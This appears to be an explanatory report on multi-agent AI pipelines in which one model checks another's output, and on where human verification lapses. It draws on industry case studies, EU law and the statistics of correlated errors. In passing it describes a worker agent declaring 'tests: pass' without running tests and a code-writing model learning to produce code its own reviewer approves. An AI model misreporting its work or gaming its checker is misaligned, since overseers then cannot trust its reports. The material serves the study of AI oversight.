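# When AI agents check each other's work: where human oversight drops out and what the checks catch

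## What it means for AI agents to check each other's work

Companies and software teams now give whole tasks to AI systems, and many have a second AI system check the result before anyone uses it. Human organisations have long used similar checks, such as having one employee prepare a payment and a colleague approve it. But when AI systems do both jobs, the person responsible for the outcome may see the work late, see only a summary, or never see it.

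### Agents and pipelines

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it can only write replies to the instructions it is given. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Each round builds on the one before, so a finished output can depend on many small decisions that nobody sees unless they look for them.

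A pipeline is a set of agents in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The worker is the agent that produces an output, and the checker is the agent or model that judges whether that output is acceptable. Many pipelines also have a coordinating agent, which divides the task among the other agents and collects their results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a working example in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel. It reads their findings, decides whether to search further, and then passes everything to a citation agent, which finds the place in the sources that supports each claim. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the chunks of text by which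 providers bill) as an ordinary chat.

Pipelines can also form without anyone designing them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe departments that each automate their own work, until the agent that processes a new hire has to interact with the agents that open IT accounts and set up payroll. This had mostly not happened by mid-2026. The marketplaces, insurers and financial firms that Reid and colleagues consulted for their later report rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding.

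A program that coordinates AI agents can mark a task complete without anyone checking the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) sketches a typical coordinating program, which treats a task as complete once the worker's output contains a completion marker, no subtasks remain open and the declaration has held for two rounds. None of these conditions requires anyone to run a test or open a source. A later stage may then search the output for the words "tests: pass" and treat them as proof, although the worker could have written them without running anything. The example is schematic and does not come from a real product, but coordination is easy to mistake for checking because completed tasks look much the same on a dashboard whether or not the work is correct.

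*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) sorts real checking into three designs: an agent checks its own work, a separate agent or system checks it, or a gate in the pipeline stops the work until it passes. Meiklejohn ranks the gate as strongest because the agent doing the work cannot ignore it. That seems right, though a gate's value depends on the quality of its test.

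### An invented example

In this invented example, a US bus company is considering electric buses, and a planner asks a pipeline of agents what the electricity would cost. The buses would cover two million miles a year, and the company pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The coordinating agent splits the job into research, writing and checking. The research agent finds a table of energy use in a European operator's annual report, which lists a comparable bus at 1.4 in a column headed "kWh/km". The agent misreads the unit and records "1.4 kWh per mile" in its notes. The writing agent receives the notes but not the report. It multiplies 1.4 by two million miles and by 15 cents, and drafts a page that puts the cost at $420,000 a year.

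Next, the checking agent receives the draft and the notes, with instructions to confirm that the notes support every figure. It finds 1.4 kWh per mile in both, repeats the multiplication, gets the same answer and passes the draft. The coordinating agent then writes a short summary telling the planner that electricity will cost about $420,000 a year and that all figures have been checked. The planner reads the summary and puts the number in the budget.

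A mile is about 1.6 kilometres, so the buses would use about 2.25 kWh per mile, and the bill would come to roughly $676,000. The wrong figure is too low by a quarter of a million dollars but looks ordinary, so nobody questions it. The checker followed its instructions and confirmed that the draft matched the notes, but the error was already in the notes, and the checker never received the page that would have exposed it. Reid and colleagues call the underlying weakness a task verification gap, in which each agent's piece is checked but no agent compares the final output with what the user asked for. Even that comparison would have helped the planner only if the agent making it had gone back to the operator's table.

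### Misses and false alarms

A checker can make two kinds of error. A miss is a bad output that the checker passes, as happened with the bus budget. A false alarm is a correct or harmless output that the checker flags as bad, such as a sound draft rejected over a rounded number. Either error rate means little without the other, because a checker can avoid all false alarms by passing everything, or all misses by flagging everything.

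Together, the two rates determine how much a pass should raise confidence in a draft. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are right, and a checker raises a false alarm on 5% of those, so it passes 855 of them. If it misses half of the 100 wrong drafts, it passes 905 drafts in all, and about 94% of those are right, up from 90% before the check. If it misses only 10, the share rises to almost 99%. If it misses 95, the share is exactly 90%, the same as before the check. That checker still passes 950 drafts and rejects 50, so it can look useful to someone who sees only those totals.

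The miss rate also depends on the kind of error. The checker in the bus example missed every mistake that was already in the notes because of how the check was designed. A more capable model given the same two documents would have had little evidence of such a mistake.

A model can miss errors in an answer even when it can solve the problem itself. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. The number fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 when it included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve one of the elementary problems when asked separately, but made mistakes when it was shown the wrong answers. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model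 are very weak evidence of miss rates today.

Published figures more often concern false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of a product that uses a team of agents to review software changes, reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. A low rate of false alarms helps whoever has to read the findings, but this figure comes from the vendor, omits false alarms that nobody marked, and doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed.

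### Where the person drops out

Human verification means that a person examines an output against evidence rather than only approving it. In the bus example, the planner had the right to approve the number and did, but verifying it would have meant opening the operator's report and finding the row. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this distinction in terms of authority (the formal right to decide) and capacity (the time, attention and access to the underlying material that a person needs to understand the decision). The decision still goes through when nobody has both.

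An oversight gap is a point where an output takes effect even though nobody has verified it or could have verified it from what they were shown. Three situations fit this definition, and small changes to the bus example produce each one.

In the simplest case, no person checks the work. The pipeline writes $420,000 directly into the budgeting software, and the planner sees it only if they happen to scroll past it. An organisation may choose this deliberately for low-stakes, reversible work. The gap is at least easy to find, because an expected signature is missing.

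Alternatively, a person looks only at a summary or at another agent's verdict, as in the example above. The planner could not have found the error by studying those two lines, because they did not include the unit. Telling people to be more careful does not help here, because they need different material in front of them. The gap is also hard to detect afterwards. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that the records look the same whether the person inspected the work or relied on a green tick.

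Finally, a person may check the output carefully, but only after it has taken effect. Suppose an analyst opens the operator's report in the spring and spots the unit error at once, three months after the company signed its electricity contract. The company can use the lesson next time, but the money is already committed. How much the delay matters depends almost entirely on whether someone can undo the action.

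Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that organisations drift into approving work without verifying it as volume grows. They compare the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which a person can properly verify them. A reviewer who needs half an hour per change and has six hours a day can verify twelve. If agents deliver sixty, each gets six minutes. Beyond some ratio of the two rates, they argue, verification stops working altogether, and adding automated checks makes matters worse because busy reviewers look at the check results instead of the work. The paper offers no measurements to support this argument. The limit on reviewers' time is harder to dispute than the sharp threshold, which depends heavily on the paper's assumptions, including that every decision needs its own signature. The model would not fit a team that verified one change in five properly and was open about not having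 read the rest.

### Why checking goes to models

Developers use AI to check AI work because of volume, speed and cost. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Which answer is better, however, is a more subjective question than whether a figure is right. Anthropic used a model to grade the output of its research system and could score hundreds of reports this way. Human testers still found problems that the automated tests had missed. They noticed that early versions of the agents preferred web pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers, even though the published grading criteria include source quality.

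The pressure on human review is clearest in software. Code output per engineer at Anthropic tripled in a year, human review became the bottleneck, and reviewers only skimmed many changes. The company's reviewing agents take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 per change. After the company introduced them, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Only a person can approve a change. Judging by these numbers, the alternative to a reviewing agent was often a hurried skim, which is the best argument for using one.

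*Beyond Code Generation*, a 2026 paper on software development, compares firms that budget for AI licences before they budget for verification to a factory that adds machines without adding inspectors, so that work queues at inspection instead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same imbalance with two cost curves. More computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts keep the cost of verifying it high. The paper concludes that firms will not wait for verification to catch up, because the savings from going ahead without it are too large. Using agents to check the work would lower the cost of verification only if an agent's approval can stand in for verification.

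### Origins

Banks have long required one employee to enter a transaction and another to confirm it, and the launch crews of American Minuteman missiles must turn two keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Offices that stored data on punched cards went further by having a second operator retype every record from the source and a machine compare the two versions. In 2023, researchers had language models both do the work and check it. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) had pairs of chat agents play roles and work through a task together, so that a person no longer had to steer the conversation. In June, Zheng and colleagues (2023) published their study of models as judges. In July, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulated software company in which agents in roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester talked in pairs until they reached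 consensus. In August, *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranged agents in an assembly line that ran from a product manager to a quality engineer. Its first versions overlooked errors during review, so the team had the engineer agent run its code as well.

Reid and colleagues count this separation of duties among the practices organisations can extend to AI agents, but they warn that many agents running from one specification can all carry the same flaw. The punched-card operator was a different person from the first typist and worked from the original document, whereas a checking agent may be a copy of the worker, prone to the same errors, and may see only the worker's notes. It is therefore unclear when a second agent's approval is evidence that the work is right.

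## Where people still check the work and where they have stopped

Some software teams already let changes into their product when only agents have approved them, while others have added an AI reviewer but still require a person's approval. Most of the detailed accounts come from software. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, who puts coding about a year ahead of other industries. Stewart worries that so much work piles up for audit that nobody can truly be accountable for it.

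### A product that agents write and review

In August 2025 a small team at OpenAI started a software product from an empty code repository. The team made it a rule that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write all the code, tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that after five months the repository held about a million lines and that hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers had used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

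Changes to the code arrive as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that others can inspect before someone merges it, which makes it part of the product. Many companies require a colleague's approval before the merge. On this team a change takes the following path:

1. An engineer describes the task in a prompt.
2. Codex examines the current state of the code and writes the change. If the task is to fix a bug, it first reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure, then operates the repaired application and records a second video.
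3. Codex opens the pull request, reviews its own change and requests reviews from other agents.
4. Codex responds to the comments and revises the change until all the reviewing agents are satisfied. People may review it too, but nobody has to.
5. Codex repairs any failures that occur when the software is built, and turns to a person only when the matter needs judgement.
6. The change goes into the product, and Codex often does the merging itself.

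This path requires no one except the engineer who sets the task, which is a simple gap in oversight that the team chose deliberately. The videos narrow the gap a little, since an engineer who wanted to verify a fix could watch the application work instead of reading the code. Step 5 is less reassuring because Codex decides which cases need human judgement, so nobody is asked to review a change that it wrongly treats as routine.

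Lopopolo says the team works this way because human attention had become the bottleneck. Three engineers merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in the five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is an average of almost 670 lines each, so to review everything, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day, not counting code that agents wrote and later replaced. When agents produce changes much faster than people can look at them, Lopopolo argues, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The team therefore has few checks that can block a merge, and it often reruns intermittently failing tests later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible on a team with low output.

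The engineers still decide what to build, turn users' complaints into criteria that a finished change must meet, and judge the results. They also work on the rules that the agents follow. Codex tends to copy patterns that already exist in the code, including poor ones, and at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up after it but could not keep pace. The engineers then wrote their preferences into the repository as fixed rules, and background agents now look for violations and open pull requests to fix them. According to Lopopolo, a person can review most of these in under a minute, and they merge automatically. In that time a reviewer can see that a change looks like cleanup, but can rarely establish that it altered nothing else.

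Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, raised the main objection within a week. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) reads all the measures in the account as serving the code's internal quality, which means keeping it orderly and easy to change. Böckeler finds no verification that the product does what it should. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain large programs.

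The objection is a little too strong, because the agents do run the application, reproduce bugs and test their fixes. The experiment shows that a team can ship a working product this way, but Lopopolo doesn't report how many faulty changes the agents approved, how long the faults stayed in the product, or whether users found them before the agents did. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't know whether the design of an entirely agent-written product will stay coherent over years.

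The practice has spread beyond OpenAI. Conor Bronsdon, who hosts a podcast on AI, no longer reads code and tells others to stop too. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a stricter sequence than OpenAI's. Bronsdon defines the task and its limits. A worker agent then writes the change and runs automated checks on it. If the checks fail, the change goes back to the worker. If they pass, agents built on another company's models review it. A "team lead" model then verifies the reviewers' findings, reruns all the checks on the exact final version and decides whether the change is ready to merge. Bronsdon steps in only for exceptions and questions of judgement.

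In this design, as in OpenAI's, a model has the authority to approve work, but two features make its approval more trustworthy. The reviewers come from a different model family than the worker, and the final checks run on the version that will enter the product, so a late revision cannot go in unchecked. However, Bronsdon describes only one person's working habits and gives no count of errors.

### Designs that keep a person near the decision

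OpenAI also has an AI model review every pull request in its internal repositories, according to Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The company tried the reviewer on one team, extended it to all staff and then released it to customers. About 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. That figure dates from the GPT-5 generation of models, so the current reviewer is probably better.

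In this design, the reviewer comments on changes but does not approve them, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem, ignore the comment or leave it for later. Developers stop reading a tool that wastes their time, so Trębacz's team had to choose how much the reviewer reports. When GPT-5 is told to list every possible issue, it finds more of the real bugs but raises many false alarms. Telling it to report only serious bugs has the opposite effect. Trębacz's proposed rule is that a comment is worth making if the damage it may prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the loss from acting on it if it is wrong.

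Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer finds a possible bug that would cost $2,000, and that such findings are right 30% of the time. Commenting saves $600 on average. If a developer needs an hour to check the comment, at $100, and a wrong comment does another $200 of harm 70% of the time, the average cost is $240 and the reviewer should comment. If the bug would cost only $500, the average saving falls to $150 and the reviewer should stay silent, despite the 30% chance of a bug. Silence from a reviewer built this way therefore means that it found nothing worth a developer's time, and the code may still contain bugs.

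Trębacz has seen developers start to treat the review as proof that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how often known problems ship anyway, and Trębacz says this is not yet a prominent problem. Checking the reviewer also takes effort. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on older code was mistaken and found only after an hour of close work that the reviewer was right. Few developers will spend an hour on each comment, so many must either trust the reviewer or dismiss it.

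The reviewer and the agent that writes the code are also parts of the same model, and Trębacz says the writer may learn to produce code that its own reviewer passes. Others in the industry would not allow this arrangement. Elena Kvochko, the founder of Trustguard AI, compares the worker and checker to a newspaper's writer and editor. She told Oreskovic that the two must be separate AI systems because "You don't want AI to grade its own work."

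Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how an engineering leader gradually handed work to agents after taking over a team with a large backlog of unfinished tasks. One group of agents read through the backlog, checked whether anyone was already working on each item, and scored the unclaimed items for complexity. A second group wrote code changes for the items of low and medium complexity. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked the ones that should have come to a person. They then taught the agents to bring such decisions to them directly. The agents also wrote a weekly report of their mistakes, and over the following weeks the leader gave them harder changes and less guidance.

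Human review here starts at 100% and shrinks as evidence comes in. OpenAI's team also handed review to agents over time, but Lopopolo attributes this to a shortage of human attention, not to the agents' record of reliability. Anthropic recommends tracking which kinds of task each agent has proved reliable on, extending its freedom one kind at a time, and testing again when the underlying model changes. Some of its teams limit how much work agents may do in a day so that people can keep up with the review. This addresses the problem Romanchuk and Bondar identified, that decisions arrive faster than people can verify them. Few other companies seem to want such a limit, presumably because it gives up some of the speed they bought the agents for.

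Anthropic's engineers have sent agents to handle 500 bug fixes "independently", which could mean that nobody approved the fixes or that nobody guided the agents while they worked. Anthropic does not say how many successes earn an agent more freedom, or how many failures take it away.

### How to read Google DeepMind's 88%

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the closest thing to a company-wide measure. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), it found that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". About 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *AI 开始"自我改进"，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains how DeepMind counts. As of September, AI had produced 91.3% of the code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (also called pull requests)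 counted as fully autonomous. To qualify, a merge request had to involve fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% needed people to set a direction, correct the agent repeatedly or rewrite important parts themselves.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much people still oversee the work. Huxiu puts the share at Anthropic and OpenAI at between 80% and 90%, close to DeepMind's, but a company could report such a number even if its engineers guided nearly every change.

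But the 88% counts instructions, so it does not measure human verification either. An engineer who sends an agent five messages and never opens the code has contributed to a change without verifying it. A change would count as fully autonomous even if an engineer sent one message, then read the finished code line by line and found it sound. The figure does show that most work at DeepMind in September 2026 still involved a person at some stage, which would make an OpenAI-style path the exception there.

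What people check is also changing. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the company's podcast that agents at DeepMind now choose some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, run them and manage part of the computing budget. People can still see the agents' reasoning, but DeepMind has not said how much of the budget the agents control. A badly chosen experiment mostly wastes computing time. The harm is harder to limit if a wrong result goes into the design of the next model, and visible reasoning protects against that only if someone reads it.

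### What repository counts and surveys can measure

Public code repositories show who opened, commented on and merged each pull request, so they seem well suited to counting changes that agents both wrote and reviewed. Research has concentrated on other questions, however. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests by autonomous coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They observe that earlier work mostly examined how productive such agents are and how often projects accept their changes, and left the dynamics of human review largely unexplored.

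Human reviews would be hard to count reliably in any case. An agent that works through an engineer's account leaves the engineer's name on the merge, so the record can show a human approval that never happened. Even when a person did approve a change, they may have barely looked at it. Public projects also differ from the private repositories where companies such as OpenAI do most of their work.

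Surveys cover those companies, but their questions are broader. *UK firms using AI assistants but multi-agent workflows lag* (Williams, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Slalom in which 31% of businesses in the UK and Ireland used workflows with several agents. All 417 respondents led companies that had begun or were pursuing AI adoption, so the share among businesses in general must be lower. The figure is still hard to reconcile with the consultations by Reid and colleagues, who found that organisations outside coding rarely connected agents deliberately. Perhaps many of Slalom's respondents counted any process in which staff use more than one AI tool as a "multi-agent workflow". A workflow with several agents also may not include a checker.

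Research by the market research company GWI found that some UK business leaders use one AI to check the facts in another's output, although they know that AI makes mistakes (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). It also found that 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Just under four in ten reported rework as a result, and 35% had complaints from customers. These figures do not show whether cross-checking helps. Leaders might start cross-checking after a bad decision, so those who do it could report more past errors even if it prevents new ones. Leaders who consult a second AI may also read the source themselves.

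Managers' answers about human checking depend heavily on what they count as a check. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that 99% of 1,000 UK decision-makers surveyed said their staff regularly check the output of tools such as ChatGPT. The AI company UnlikelyAI released the survey. The lightest were quick "sense checks" with little verification (18%), and the most thorough meant doing part or all of the work again by hand (20%). Another 18% of the answers concern staff who ignore the output entirely. Redoing the task would count as human verification as this report uses the term. A sense check usually would not, because the planner in the bus example could have done one and still passed the $420,000 figure.

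Some AI errors get past whatever checks companies have. In a survey described in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. This figure may understate the problem because it leaves out errors that no audit caught, though it covers anything from a wrong date in a slide to a false figure in published accounts.

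Based on these sources, pipelines with several agents seem common among companies that already use AI heavily, and at least some teams let agents approve each other's work. Nobody has published a good figure for how often an agent gives the final approval before an output takes effect.

### When to drop the human

Companies that remove a person from a step usually justify it by saying that the stakes are low, that mistakes are easy to undo, or that the agent has a good record. The first two affect the extra cost of finding an error later. Review before release is worthwhile when that extra cost, multiplied by the chance that the output is wrong and the chance that the reviewer notices, exceeds the cost of the review and the delay.

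Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and a human reviewer catches 60% of the faults. If a fault costs an extra $200 to fix once it reaches users, reviewing a change before release saves $6 on average, which is less than the cost of five minutes of an engineer's time. If the fault costs an extra $20,000, the same review saves $600 on average. OpenAI's team is in effect claiming that nearly all its changes resemble the first case, which is plausible for an internal product with a few hundred users.

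Bronsdon would decide what people review by the stakes, and would still have them read code for critical infrastructure or anything that could endanger lives. But somebody has to recognise which changes those are. In Anthropic's backlog example, agents sorted the tasks by complexity, which is easier to judge than stakes, but a simple change can have high stakes. For example, raising the maximum payment that a banking program will release without a second signature might take a one-character edit. An agent would score that edit as simple, even though it could be far more dangerous than a complex one.

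Reversibility has a similar limitation. A team can undo a software change in minutes once it knows the change is bad, but the damage depends on how soon someone notices, and other work builds on the mistake in the meantime. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, so an uncorrected fault can multiply. Some outputs also lead to actions that nobody can undo. The bus company, for example, could have corrected its budget at any time before it signed the electricity contract.

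Under a rule based on track record, people reduce their checks as evidence about the agent accumulates, so they don't have to guess at the stakes of each case. The clearest example is a Utah pilot, begun on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot uses a single AI, so it provides no evidence about agents reviewing each other, but it gives specific numbers for when human checks are reduced, which most company accounts leave vague.

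If physicians find no bad prescription among the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so 0.6% may well be acceptable. That rate would be far too high for a drug with dangerous interactions, and a regulator who applied the same rule would need a much longer first stage.

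In the last stage, prescriptions go out unseen, and a physician who checks a weekly sample can notice that the AI has started to make more mistakes but cannot protect the patients outside the sample. Noticing may also be slow. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician looked at 20 a week (an invented number), a week's sample would contain an error only about 18% of the time, so the first error would take more than five weeks to appear on average. If the company replaces the underlying model in the meantime, the 500 earlier decisions become evidence about a different system, which is why Anthropic's advice to test again after a model change matters. Companies that update their models every few months may never gather enough evidence about any one model to justify having stopped reviewing each prescription.

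### What the law requires

The most detailed legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Most of the pipelines described so far fall outside it. An agent that tidies up a company's code or estimates an electricity bill is not normally high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't stop the company from letting a second agent approve the result.

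If a system qualifies, the provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

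Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so when the risk is low, it seems acceptable for people to review only a sample of outputs or to review them afterwards. The article's standards for the quality of oversight are harder to meet. A reviewer who can reverse a decision but sees only a checker's verdict would struggle to interpret the output or spot a malfunction, so the company would have a weak case that its oversight is effective.

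A much stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system tries to establish who someone is by comparing, for example, a face on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock, are exempt. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match can do some of the worst harm in these areas, so the exception may remove much of the protection.

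The Act requires both reviewers to be "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so a second AI cannot serve as either one. A police force or a stadium operator could use one model to propose a match and another to test it, but two people would still have to examine the match afterwards. The Act's introductory recitals allow the system to record the two verifications in its logs, although the logs cannot establish whether either person compared the faces.

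None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

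An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already applies to some pipelines. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A decision checked only by a second model is still solely automated, so the rule still covers it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the rule also covers a decision that a person signs without looking. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

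The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. The reasoning could plausibly extend to a checker whose verdict a company nearly always follows, though the court has not ruled on such a case.

Neither Article 14, Article 22 nor Utah's pilot has a provision that lets an AI count as the human reviewer or as one of two human reviewers. The pilot lets the physician review fewer prescriptions as the record grows, and the prescriptions the physician no longer reviews are issued on a single AI's decision alone.

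## Why two checkers can agree and both be wrong

A checking agent's approval is good evidence only if it would probably have objected to a wrong output. That depends on how often the checker is wrong on the items the worker got wrong, which its overall error rate does not measure.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a worker and a checker each answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a source supports a claim. Let p₁ be the share of items on which the worker is wrong and p₂ the share on which the checker would be wrong. The error correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how strongly the two tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and rises as the mistakes overlap more than chance would produce. The share of all items on which both are wrong is:

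p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same false claims, but the formula holds for any two kinds of mistake. The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second term is the extra overlap. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the standard deviation of a model's record is √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is defined as the extra overlap divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the extra overlap equals the correlation times that product.

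The worked example below also assumes that an error passes whenever both agents are wrong. This is true for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, but it is too pessimistic for open-ended ones. Two agents that both miscalculate an electricity bill may get different figures, and the mismatch would show that at least one of them was wrong.

Suppose a worker is wrong on 10% of 1,000 outputs and a checker would be wrong on 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker is wrong on 5% of the worker's 100 errors, so about 5 errors pass. If the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, is 0.3, it adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2% of all outputs. That is roughly 20 more errors, so about 25 pass. A checker that is wrong only 5% of the time overall therefore misses a quarter of the worker's errors, five times what a team would expect from the checker's average error rate alone.

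The share of items that both models get wrong can't exceed the smaller of their two error rates, so at most 50 errors can pass here. The overlap reaches that limit when ρ is about 0.69, and ρ can reach 1 only if both models have the same error rate. The overlap could also be zero, with ρ slightly negative, if the checker were right on every item the worker got wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also define coverage as the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. It equals 1 − (overlap / smaller error rate). Here the better model is the checker, which makes 50 errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the worker disagrees with the checker on 45 of those, so coverage is 90%. At ρ = 0.3, coverage falls to about 51%.

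| Error correlation | Errors that pass | Items on which the two disagree | Coverage | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 140 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 100 | 51% | 97.3% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 50 | 50 | 0% | 94.7% |

Without a check, 90% of the outputs would be right, so the checker helps even when coverage is zero. It is more accurate than the worker and still catches half of the worker's errors. A checker that made exactly the same mistakes as the worker would catch none of them.

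The number of disagreements is a misleading measure of how well the check works. As the two models' mistakes overlap more, more errors get through, but the models disagree less often and the checker raises fewer false alarms. If the pipeline sends disagreements to a person, that person also has less to do, so the whole process seems to run more smoothly.

A team that wants to let fewer errors pass can look for a checker whose mistakes are less like the worker's, or for one that makes fewer mistakes. If ρ starts at 0.3, halving it cuts the errors that pass from about 25 to about 15 but raises false alarms from about 25 to 35. Halving the checker's error rate instead cuts the errors that pass to about 17 and false alarms to about 8. If ρ starts below about 0.18, halving the error rate leads to fewer passed errors and fewer false alarms than halving ρ.

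Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse checker may also be less accurate. For instance, a checker with half the correlation but twice the error rate would let through about 24 errors, almost the same number as before, and raise about three times as many false alarms. A different model therefore also needs to be good at the task.

To estimate ρ, a team needs many items whose right answers it knows, because chance could easily hide the effect of correlated mistakes in a sample of 100 outputs. With the error rates above, both models would be wrong on two or three of those outputs if ρ were 0.3, and probably on none if their mistakes were unrelated.

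The correlation also depends on what the checker can see. In the bus example, even a checker from another company would have missed every mistake in the research agent's notes, because it would have had only those notes to compare the draft with.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Under the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), a majority vote becomes more reliable as judges are added, provided that each judge is right more often than not and that they vote independently. For example, nine independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would produce a wrong majority on fewer than one item in 1,000.

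Correlated judges do much worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey research:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of judges, and ρ is now the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview nine people on one street, who resemble each other more than nine people from across the country do. Averaging similar answers cancels out less of the random variation than averaging independent ones. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would cancel out as much as the N judges' votes do.

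At ρ = 0.1, nine judges count as 9 / 1.8, or 5, independent votes. At ρ = 0.44, which Kohli measured for nine leading models on a test of which answer is better, they count as 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more judges barely helps at that point, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 when ρ = 0.44.

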